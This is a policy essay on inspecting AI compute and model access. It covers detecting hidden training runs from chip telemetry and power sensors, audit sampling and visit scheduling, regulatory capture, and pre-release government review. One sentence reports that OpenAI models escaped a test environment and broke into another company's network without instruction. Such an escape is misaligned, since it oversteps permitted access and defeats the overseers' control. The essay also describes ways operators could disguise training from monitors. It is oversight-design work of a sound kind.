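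The legal basis for the bureau's control over remote access is uncertain. The bureau used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside the export rules (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), and it supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House has passed this bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license remote access (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026), but it is not yet law. If a court rejected the bureau's new reading of the rules, the bureau might keep its control over shipments but lose control over later rentals.

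Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are also exempt. WilmerHale notes that the exemption does not cover systems that generate new content. The same chips can do either job, so inspectors cannot tell from the hardware whether a data centre qualifies and need evidence of what the chips are running.

### Telling training from ordinary use

When a model answers a question, data passes through it in one direction. Training adds a second pass in the reverse direction and then an update of the model's numbers. The second pass takes about twice as much computation as the first. These extra steps change how much power and memory a chip uses from moment to moment. A classifier, which is software that sorts cases into categories, can learn to recognise this pattern without access to the model or the data.

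Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether training can be detected from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, ordinary model use and unrelated work such as video rendering, on nine types of chip. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else.

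Even this error rate would produce many false alarms, because most jobs are legal. Suppose a cloud provider screens 10,000 jobs and 100 of them are undeclared training. The classifier would flag 99 of the 100 and about 300 of the other 9,900, so about three out of four flags would be wrong. An agency would need either enough staff to follow up every flag or a setting that flags fewer jobs but misses more violations. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators to prefer more sensitivity and cloud providers to prefer fewer false alarms. If providers run the classifier, the agency should therefore choose the setting.

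A company that wants to hide training will also try to make it look like ordinary use. Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. On disguises it had not seen, its accuracy averaged about 92%, but ranged from 43% to 87% on the hardest cases. Ansari had noted two months earlier that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. The new results suggest that disguising training is difficult, but that a company with skilled engineers would have a real chance of succeeding.

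These results also assume that the readings are genuine. A cloud customer cannot normally interfere with the provider's equipment, so a provider can use the classifier on its customers now. But a company that owns its data centre controls the software that reports the readings, so it could invent them, or replay readings from a lawful job while another job runs. Better classifiers cannot solve this, because the data would look normal.

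An inspector could instead bring a separate instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and took five-second recordings. They could sort the chip's work into training, ordinary model use and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. When they disguised training in several ways, an improved classifier caught almost all the disguised runs, although one disguise often escaped detection until they added another rule.

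The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%, depending on the method and model. At those rates, the 58 days of training that the permit allowed in the earlier example would take between 81 and 189 days on the same chips, so even a disguise that works gives an informant or a visiting inspector more time to discover the run.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, and the sensor requires physical access and probably a continuous official presence. It may also pick up trade secrets, since other researchers have recovered details of models from similar signals. An agency would need far fewer than 50,000 sensors. If a hidden job used a tenth of the chips in a cluster and inspectors put sensors on 30 chips chosen at random, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of those chips was running the job. This works only if the operator does not know which chips have sensors or cannot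 keep the job off them, so inspectors would have to hide the sensors or move them without warning.

A better solution might be a meter inside the chip that counts operations and resists tampering. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they were designed for debugging and software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. An agency that starts work in 2027 should not base its plans on them.

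### Digital opacity

Digital opacity is the difficulty of inspecting an activity through electronic records that the inspected company produces and controls. The company can alter the records, and non-experts may struggle to interpret them. A food inspector can test a sample from a kitchen, but an AI inspector who asks how much computing a training run used will usually receive a file from the developer. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on figures that companies report themselves, and that none had an independent technical way to verify them.

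Inspectors can partly address this by comparing records from people with different interests. In the over-limit run, the managers logged 35 million chip-hours of training as work for customers. If chips rent for $2 an hour, those customers should have paid about $70 million. Even an inspector who doesn't understand AI would have good reason to suspect the log if the accounts showed no such payments. To hide the run, the managers would also have to falsify invoices and bank records, which would involve more people and expose them to charges of accounting fraud.

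Companies could also send the agency a digital fingerprint of each day's log, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. The agency could then detect later changes without holding the log itself. But a fingerprint would not expose entries that were already false when the company sent it, such as those in the over-limit run if the managers made them on the day.

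Expertise is harder to replace. A log entry for an "evaluation" that used 2 million chip-hours may look ordinary to a lawyer, but an engineer would ask why a test needed as much computing as a large training run. Inspectors also need to choose which dates and systems to examine, and to extract the records themselves. If company staff extract the records, they may leave out the relevant jobs, perhaps without intending to deceive anyone.

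### Who can use a restricted model

Checking model access depends on such records even more than checking compute does. In the first section's example, a developer reserves its cyber version for vetted security firms. Suppose that in 2026 it has approved 200 of them. An inspector has to establish that only those firms can use that version and that they are who they claim to be.

Identity files should show how the developer confirmed each firm's existence, ownership and business. The searches of company filings that Avellar recommends for chip buyers would also work for these checks. Firms need to be rechecked after approval, because a firm can change hands and an analyst can take a password to a new job. The inspector should check when the developer last confirmed each firm and whether it removes access for people who leave.

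The inspector should compare the list of firms approved for access with the settings on the developer's servers, which determine who actually has it. If the list has 200 firms but 212 can reach the restricted version, someone has to explain the other 12. Reading every approval file in detail may take too long, but a random sample can be effective. If 10 of the 200 approvals are improper, a sample of 50 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, though the inspector still has to recognise it as improper.

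Usage logs record which account used which version, and when. A firm with ten analysts that sends requests day and night from several countries may be sharing or reselling its access. The log has to record which safeguards were on as well as the model's name, because the two versions may be the same model with a filter switched on or off. If a technician switches off the filter for an ordinary customer, a log that records only the name will look normal.

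Inspectors could test this control without relying on the log by opening ordinary accounts under names the developer does not recognise and sending test questions that only the restricted version should answer. The developer would have no opportunity to edit the results. A single answer would prove that the control had failed for that account. Refusals would prove less, since the fault may affect other customers.

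Custody of the weights matters because anyone who steals them can run the restricted version without an account. An inspector can ask the company to list every copy, who can read it and what would stop someone from sending it outside the company. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it is relatively easy to verify that a data centre can prevent the theft of chips, but harder to verify the much stronger security that weights need. Unlike stealing a chip, copying the weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector can find weak security or an unrecorded copy on the company's servers but cannot prove that no other copy exists.

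Customer records do not cover internal use, so an inspector can easily overlook it. The inspector needs a list of the employees and automated systems that may use the model without its filter, and of the tasks they may perform. The inspector can roughly check that list against compute records. For example, if the servers for the restricted version ran for a million chip-hours in a month and customers' requests account for 700,000, the developer should be able to explain the other 300,000.

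### How many visits

Grunewald estimates that about 70 data centre visits a month for every million chips would give inspectors a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, provided that they visit larger sites more often. The visits would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the purchase price of the chips.

The figures that follow are arithmetic based on this estimate and are not Grunewald's own. They assume that all sites are the same size and that visits occur at random. If a site receives an average of r visits a month, the chance of at least one visit in t months is

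1 − e^(−rt),

where e is about 2.718. For a 95% chance, rt must be about 3, since 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 0.95. Over six months this means 0.5 visits per site a month. Seventy visits a month at that rate would cover 140 sites, with an average of about 7,000 chips each. The total is 840 visits a year, so each one would cost about $3,000.

The calculation also assumes that a visit always finds a diversion that has taken place. The table shows what happens if it does not.

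| Visits a month per million chips | Share of diversions that one visit finds | Detection within six months | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | All | 78% | $1.25 million |
| 70 | All | 95% | $2.5 million |
| 70 | Half | 78% | $2.5 million |
| 140 | Half | 95% | $5 million |
| 70 | One in ten | 26% | $2.5 million |

If each visit finds only half of diversions, detection falls from 95% to about 78%, and the agency has to double its visits to return to 95%. This assumes that each visit has an independent chance of finding a diversion. If half of diverters have a deception that fools every inspector, 70 visits a month will detect only about 48% of diversions, and no number of visits will detect more than 50%. To detect more, the agency would need to change the method of inspection, for example by adding a delay-based location check.

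How much an inspector finds on a visit depends partly on how many chips they examine. Grunewald suggests counting the servers and choosing a small number for closer inspection. If one server in ten is not what the records claim, an inspector who examines 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one of these. If only one in a hundred is wrong, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would have to examine about 300 servers to reach 95%. An inspector on a brief visit can therefore detect the removal of most of a site's chips but will often miss a small theft from a large hall.

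Grunewald regards $2.5 million as an upper bound, because auditors would look for cheaper methods. That may be optimistic, since $3,000 a visit has to cover travel, wages and perhaps a full day of checking serial numbers. But even at $10,000 a visit, the total would be $8.4 million a year, less than 0.02% of the price of the chips.

Avellar's objection to routine visits is more serious for the agency than for the chip buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security makes only about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all controlled goods, according to Grunewald. Two million chips alone would require 1,680 visits. The Commerce Department's inspector general also found that the bureau has struggled to manage the checks it already makes in China and Hong Kong (Commerce OIG 2026). For this reason, Grunewald would have importers hire accredited private auditors.

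### When and where to visit

The operator must not be able to predict the visits. If inspectors come on the first day of every second month, a company can lend its chips to a forbidden user for eight weeks and have them back in the racks for the inspection, so the agency will detect almost nothing. Random intervals prevent this without adding visits. The agency could draw lots each morning, giving every site a one-in-sixty chance of a visit that day. Each site would still get about one visit every two months on average, but a site visited yesterday would be as likely to be visited today as any other.

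When visit dates are drawn at random, some visits will fall close together and seem wasteful. Officials may be tempted to space them out, but operators would then know when not to expect one. The agency also has to keep each date secret until inspectors arrive, because requests for building passes or hotel bookings near the site can reveal even a randomly chosen date.

Larger sites should each get more visits because they hold more of the chips. Suppose a million chips are spread over 20 large sites with 40,000 chips each and 180 small sites with about 1,100 each. If 70 monthly visits are shared equally, every site gets 0.35 a month, and the chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months is 88%. If the agency instead made 18 of the 70 visits to large sites and 52 to small ones, each large site would get 0.9 visits a month and each small site about 0.29, and the chance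 of detection would rise to 96%.

But smugglers do not choose chips at random, and they may learn that small sites get fewer visits and operate there, where the chance of detection is now 82% instead of 88%. The agency should therefore set a minimum rate for every site and add visits where it sees other warning signs, such as a new operator with no obvious customers or a chip that stops responding to location checks. It should still keep some visits purely random, because it may be wrong about what looks suspicious.

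The right frequency also depends on how long a violation lasts. Diverted chips usually stay missing, so a visit in the fifth month can still reveal the loss. The over-limit training run lasted only 29 days beyond its permit. At 0.5 visits a month, an inspector would have a 38% chance of arriving during those days. Raising that chance to 95% would require about three visits a month, and the inspector would also need some way to measure what the chips were doing. An unapproved user might need the restricted cyber model for just one afternoon, which no practical schedule of visits would catch. Software therefore has to compare the usage logs with the approval list continuously, and inspectors should spend their visits testing whether the logs are complete.

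## Employing salaried inspectors

Governments can send inspectors on periodic visits, assign a team to follow one company continuously, or give officials an office inside the company. Periodic visits are the norm. The other two, dedicated supervision and resident inspectors, cost far more per company, and governments use them fully only in banking and nuclear power.

### Visits, supervision and residence

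Most agencies rely on visits because they have too many sites for anything else. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, is responsible for about 8 million workplaces. According to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), OSHA and its state partners have the resources to visit fewer than 1% of them.

Large American banks get much closer attention. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a team of 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest. These supervisors spend most of their time reading the daily, weekly and monthly reports their bank must send. They also meet people at the bank, from board members to specialists, and ask them how they reached particular decisions. The supervisors mainly judge whether the bank manages its own risks well, and open a deeper examination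 when an answer looks incomplete.

In the earlier example of an over-limit training run, a team like this would have seen a job on 50,000 chips that was due to end on day 58. In the ninth week someone would have asked why the chips were still busy. The managers could not have hidden the extra training just by putting the hours in the wrong column. They would also have had to lie to an official who knew the project, and keep the lie consistent at the next meeting.

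The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. Its rules require operators to give them an office and the same access as regular employees, and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Resident inspectors suit a plant because they can notice physical faults, such as a leaking pump, as they walk around. They would have less to see at an AI developer's offices, where the useful records are electronic. British bank supervisors generally work from their own offices for the same reason, although one American bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, keeps staff inside banks.

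An AI inspectorate would still want inspectors on site for some jobs. Officials should examine a model's weights on the company's machines, because a second copy at the agency would give thieves a second target. Someone would also need to be there to move the power sensors described in the last section.

Stationing inspectors on site does not ensure that they notice a problem or that their agency acts on it. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors had been at the plant while the hole grew over several years. The Commission's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but agreed to let it run until February 2002.

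### When the costly forms are justified

Advocates of dedicated supervision for AI, including Peter Wills in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), point to features that AI shares with banking and nuclear power. Failures could do great damage, outsiders struggle to understand the companies, conditions change quickly, and there are few companies to watch.

AI clearly meets the condition on speed. Routine visits would probably miss the 29-day overrun, and a company can start using a new model internally the day training ends.

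Only the developers meet the condition on numbers. Perhaps three to six US companies work at the frontier, compared with 54 nuclear power plants. But the chips sit in hundreds of data centres, many of them abroad and owned by other firms, and a single restricted model may have 200 approved customers. A sensible agency would assign teams to the developers and send visiting inspectors to the data centres. It would also need a written test for when a growing company gets its own team.

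The complexity of AI systems is a reason to employ dedicated teams of inspectors. However, there is no agreed measure of risk for AI models like those that bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors use, such as the yearly probability that a reactor core will be damaged. Inspectors therefore need wide discretion, but without an agreed measure they will also find it hard to tell a confident engineer that he is wrong.

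The case that the stakes are high enough for permanent teams rests mainly on forecasts of what more capable models might do. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network without being instructed to, as five senators recount in a letter published in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). The incident was serious but did far less damage than a banking crisis.

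The comparison also assumes that dedicated supervision works where it exists, but governments may have adopted it because nuclear accidents and bank failures frighten voters. I think the best evidence that it works comes from banking. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra supervisory time, even when similar banks in other districts do not. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares such banks and finds that those with more attention held loans that were less risky and grew no more slowly.

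Supervisors had identified many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed in March 2023, but they had not made the bank fix them in time. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers.

### Whether inspections change conduct

The strongest evidence on ordinary visits comes from workplace safety, because OSHA has chosen some of its inspections by lottery. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used data from 1996 to 2006 to compare 409 randomly inspected California workplaces in high-injury industries with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The study found no effect on jobs, sales or firm survival.

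The evidence in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* is slightly weaker than the title suggests. The Department of Labor's review rates the causal evidence as moderate because the researchers did not have the list from which OSHA randomly chose firms and had to construct the comparison group themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen firms they visited. However, the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

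The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a true lottery to choose which of 13,251 unusually dangerous workplaces to inspect between 2001 and 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4% over four years, or 0.8 injuries per workplace. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, report a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries, or 9%, over five years. Part of the difference is probably because the lower estimate does not adjust for the 24% of workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later anyway.

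Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. The agency therefore spent between $1,400 and $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented, depending on which estimate is right. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would help most. Inspecting the workplaces expected to have the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many, and is a much simpler method.

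These results show that a visit from an official who earns a salary rather than a bounty can change what a company does afterwards. They apply best to failures that a company would fix once told about them, such as a data centre's carelessly kept chip register or a developer's failure to remove former customers' access. A missing guardrail is visible, and its owner usually gains little by hiding it. The OSHA studies did not measure whether inspections work on a company that is trying to deceive the inspector, for example by concealing a training run.

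An AI agency would also struggle to repeat those studies, because nobody counts illegal training runs the way insurers and employers count injuries. It could still choose some data centre visits by lottery, then compare subsequent errors in the records of visited and unvisited sites. With only a few hundred sites, it could detect a large effect but probably not one of 9%.

### The export officers who check chips

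The closest equivalent to an AI inspectorate is the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose officers visit foreign buyers to carry out about 1,500 end-use checks a year. The Center for a New American Security reported that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region through which much of the suspected chip smuggling passes. That number may have changed since.

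To start a check after shipment, a specialist in the United States uses licence and intelligence records to pick a risky shipment and notifies an officer abroad. The officer visits the buyer and sends back the results. The specialist then rates the check as favourable, unfavourable or unverified. "Unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer refused access. After a bad rating, the specialist should put the buyer on a watch list or alert the bureau's investigators.

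The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that the bureau selected 642 of 9.3 million shipments to China and Hong Kong for checks between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, or about one in 14,600. The yearly number rose from 62 in 2022 to 238 in 2023, then fell to 174 in 2024. Most exports are harmless, so a low share is not itself a failure, but it makes each check more valuable.

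Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open in the bureau's system after months or years. Officers had never carried out 23 of them. They had made most of the other 76 visits, but specialists had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. The bureau's guidance requires specialists to do this within 10 days, or 5 if the result is bad. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. As a result, specialists failed to open preliminary investigations in five cases and to put the buyers on the watch list in 13.

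The bureau's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The bureau's computer system could not send reminders, so supervisors had to open each file to find overdue checks. The inspector general blamed poor oversight, and the bureau accepted the recommendations. Overwork might cause the same backlog, so the bureau should also count how many files each specialist handles.

Lack of staff and lack of follow-through need different remedies. By the earlier estimate, 70 visits a month for every million chips would detect 95% of diversions within six months. If the agency failed to act on 15% of the sites where its officers found something, roughly the share of checks left open in the audit, it would act on only 81% of diversions. Doubling the number of visits would raise this to at most 85%, at twice the cost, whereas clearing the backlog would raise it to 95% with no extra visits.

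A designer can tell the causes of delay apart by recording the dates of the order, the visit, the agency's rating and the agency's action for every check. Long gaps before the visit suggest too few officers or uncooperative buyers, while long gaps after it suggest that nobody in the office is responsible for the file. Someone outside the inspection branch should receive a list of overdue cases every month.

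### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how long an agency can take to act after finding a suspect. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. US authorities began investigating in 2024 whether the company had broken export controls. In the official timeline given in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the following month.

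The government added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, the trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026. By then Nvidia had been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for 17 months. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the department acted about ten days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that Megaspeed was not on the list. The department had not added any company since October 2025. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. Alibaba, which owns one of the other listed companies, denies any diversion and plans to challenge the listing.

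The reason it took so long is disputed. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department's handling of the case. The delay may also have an innocent explanation, since prosecutors often prefer not to alert a suspect while they collect evidence.

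The department already knew about Megaspeed, so more inspectors might not have helped. A better rule would have required it to decide within, say, 90 days whether to stop further shipments, and to give written reasons if it waited. A prosecutor could ask for a delay, and an inspector general could review it.

The listing may also have come too late to matter much. A former official quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argued that the listing would barely restrict Megaspeed, because it lacked the extra designation that extends a listing to chips made abroad. Tom's Hardware replies that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. But the November export rule already required a licence to send such chips to Singapore and Malaysia, so the main change was that the government would now normally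 refuse the licence.

### Powers to enter and demand records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches, which limits when inspectors can enter a business. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court applied it to workplace inspections, ruling for the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm who had refused to admit an OSHA inspector who had no warrant.

The Court also made these warrants fairly easy to obtain. The agency need not suspect the company of anything if it shows that it chose the site under a general and neutral plan. Choosing data centres by lottery fits that requirement well, which is another reason to make visits random. A judge can issue the warrant without notifying the company, so the visit can still be a surprise.

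Inspectors need no warrant in "closely regulated" industries if the inspection scheme meets the conditions set in *New York v. Burger* (1987). The government must have a substantial interest, inspections without a warrant must be necessary to the scheme, and the statute must limit what inspectors may search and when. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court counted only four closely regulated industries (alcohol, firearms, mining and scrapyards) and declined to add hotels. AI development has few binding federal rules, so a designer should not assume that it would qualify as closely regulated.

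*Patel* also affects demands for records. The Court held that a hotel must be able to contest a demand for its guest register before a neutral decision-maker, without risking punishment just for refusing. An AI company would probably have the same right when an inspector asks for training logs. The statute should therefore require the company to preserve the logs at once, even if it disputes handing them over. The daily digital fingerprints described in the last section would show whether anyone altered the logs during the dispute.

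A permit system can avoid some of this trouble by making inspection a condition of the permit, as nuclear licences do. The conditions should let inspectors interview staff alone and see raw records as well as summaries. Abroad, American officers have no right of entry and depend on the buyer and its government to let them in. Their leverage is that the next licence can be refused, so a check that ends without verification should automatically have consequences.

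### Pay and funding

Inspectors who can read training logs could take very well-paid jobs elsewhere. According to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons bodies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers at frontier companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

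Becker and Stigler's method of keeping inspectors honest through high pay fails when industry pays far more than the agency. An inspector on $130,000 who could earn $500,000 in industry has no financial reason to fear dismissal, so the agency has to rely more on other safeguards against bribery and on people who value the work itself.

The total cost is still modest because so few companies need a team. Suppose six developers each have a team of 18, the middle of the Federal Reserve's range. Of these 108 officials, 30 are engineers who cost $700,000 each a year, and 78 are accountants, lawyers and investigators who cost $200,000 each. Together they cost about $37 million a year, or $6 million per developer. Paying the engineers the same as everyone else would save only $15 million. A draft House bill would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce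 Department's AI testing body, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

The harder obstacle is the civil service pay scale, so the statute should exempt a limited number of technical posts from it, as Congress has done for several financial regulators. Stable employment matters too, because few engineers would take a large pay cut for an insecure job. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer who notes that he is not speaking for OpenAI, says that officials fired a new head of the Center within days of his appointment. Its staff were reportedly under an order to stop work for much of the period in which the government was deciding how to handle the newest models.

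Financial regulators commonly fund their supervision with fees from the companies they inspect. These fees protect the agency from yearly budget fights but can make it dependent on the companies. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to a federal regulator with a more lenient reputation, which then received its fees. Congress later abolished that regulator. An AI levy should follow a formula in the statute, such as a charge per chip-hour, and companies should not be able to choose their inspector. Unlike the nineteenth-century fees described earlier, the levy would not make any official's income depend on an approval.

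Funding inspectors through taxes avoids dependence on the companies but leaves the budget to the legislature, which the companies can lobby. It may be safest to fund routine supervision with a levy, and investigations and audits of the inspectors with taxes.

### Material and cultural capture

Dedicated supervision increases the risk of capture, because the same officials meet the same company for years, use wide discretion and do much of their work in confidence. Material capture works through the official's own interests, most often the hope of a better-paid job with the company. In cultural capture, officials who spend every week with impressive and friendly people at the company gradually adopt their view of what is reasonable, even if they have no hope of a job there.

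The pay gap makes material capture an obvious worry for AI, but officials who want an industry job do not always gain by being lenient. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), found that more bank regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. They took this to suggest that banks hire people who understand demanding rules, instead of rewarding past favours. An AI inspector might advertise skill by finding a difficult violation. Because the study covers officials in general, it cannot rule out favours in particular cases.

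Cultural capture is harder to see than bribes or job offers, and it can happen without either. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and hesitated to disagree with their own superiors.

An agency can watch for both material and cultural capture. Signs of material capture include inspectors taking jobs at the company they inspected, and milder findings in their last year than in earlier years. Signs of cultural capture include supervisors no longer asking for documents beyond the standard reports, and managers repeatedly softening findings before the company sees them. A visiting colleague may notice problems that the permanent team has come to regard as normal.

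Wills collects the remedies that bank and nuclear regulators have tried. One is to reassign supervisors to a different company at least every five years. A team of 18 would then replace three or four people a year, so it would keep most of its knowledge of the company. Reassigned supervisors should stay at the agency. The body that inspects chemical weapons limits its staff to seven years' service, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that this drives away expertise.

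Another remedy is a waiting period before inspectors may join any company the agency inspects. For the engineer who earns $130,000 and could earn $500,000, a two-year ban costs $740,000 in lost pay. Many engineers would decline an inspector's job on those terms. The agency could pay former inspectors during the ban, or apply it only to the company they inspected, though that helps less when only six employers compete for the same people.

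The most useful remedy for AI is probably to examine the same question at several companies at once. A separate team could compare logged customer work with customer payments at all six developers. A developer with 35 million unpaid hours would stand out, even if its own supervisors had accepted its explanation, so the comparison would also test the supervisors. Wills also suggests overlapping agencies, outside reviews and an appointed devil's advocate. Overlap makes it harder to capture every inspector, but each agency may assume that another is handling the problem.

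### Government review of models before release

American proposals for official inspection have concentrated on models, not on training runs. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a voluntary system on 2 June 2026 and expressly created no licence or permit. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

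The government soon used other powers to restrict models anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as Gillibrand and her colleagues describe. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after private negotiations. Hyperdimensional argues that the voluntary order had become a licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including the officials, knew what a developer had to do to pass. Inspectors need written requirements to check compliance.

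The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would make review compulsory. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and before deploying substantially modified versions. They would also have to share information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment. Gottheimer argues that private testers are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

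Each review would last 30 days, with one possible extension of another 30. If the government misses the deadline, the developer may release the model. This prevents officials from blocking a product by doing nothing, but models would be approved automatically when there are too few staff to review them. Suppose six developers each submit four models a year, and a review takes a team 45 days. Two NSA teams could complete about 16 reviews. The other eight models could be released without a review, and a third team would barely be enough to cover them.

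Earlier bills would have put the work elsewhere. A 2024 Senate proposal, described in Senator Hassan's office's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, would have created a review office in the Commerce Department. A 2025 bill, whose text is on congress.wiki, would have given the work to the Energy Department and banned deployment by developers that did not take part. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that officials could have demanded a model's code, training data and weights. The minimum fine would have been $1 million a day. At that minimum, a company that expected to gain $100 million from deploying illegally could do so for 100 days before the fines exceeded the gain, even if inspectors caught it on the first day.

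The NSA has more secure facilities and cleared staff than the civilian departments, but it is an intelligence agency with its own interest in hacking tools. If it found that a model was unusually good at breaking into networks, it might want to use the model, and the public could not easily tell whether this affected the review. The bill would also do little about the over-limit run, since the NSA would first see the model after training had finished. Companies also update models often, so somebody would have to keep checking after release that customers were using the version the NSA had tested.

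## Rewarding tips, complaints and lawsuits

The first people to learn of a violation usually work for the company or one of its suppliers. American law lets them, and anyone else who notices the violation, complain to a regulator, send a tip that may earn a reward, sue on the government's behalf, or sue over their own injury.

### Four devices

A complaint is simpler than a rewarded tip or a lawsuit. Anyone can send one to an agency, which records it, has an official assess it, and decides whether to investigate. The complainant earns nothing and usually has no right to a decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal year 2025, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

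Rewarded tips take longer. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, run similar programmes. The informant must send original information before the agency asks for it, and can stay anonymous by using a lawyer. The agency then investigates. If it wins sanctions of more than $1 million, it publishes a notice, and the informant has 90 days to claim an award. Officials recommend a percentage, the informant can contest it, and the agency then issues a final order.

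An SEC award to an informant must be 10% to 30% of the money the agency collects. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes an informant who explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and saved the staff a great deal of time. The SEC approved an award but paid nothing, because it had not yet collected any money from the violators.

The third device comes from the False Claims Act, a Civil War law against cheating the government out of money. A private person files a lawsuit in the government's name and gives the evidence to the Justice Department. The case stays secret for at least 60 days, and often for years, while the department decides whether to take it over. A company found liable pays three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The person who sued gets 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the department took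 over the case, and 25% to 30% if it did not.

The Act covers only false claims involving government money. It would apply to a training run that exceeded the limit if, for example, the developer sold the model to a federal agency after falsely certifying that it had obeyed the limit. To allow private suits more widely, Congress would have to write a similar right to sue into the compute rules. Congress should expect a constitutional challenge, since a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that private suits under the Act are unconstitutional, although other courts have upheld them.

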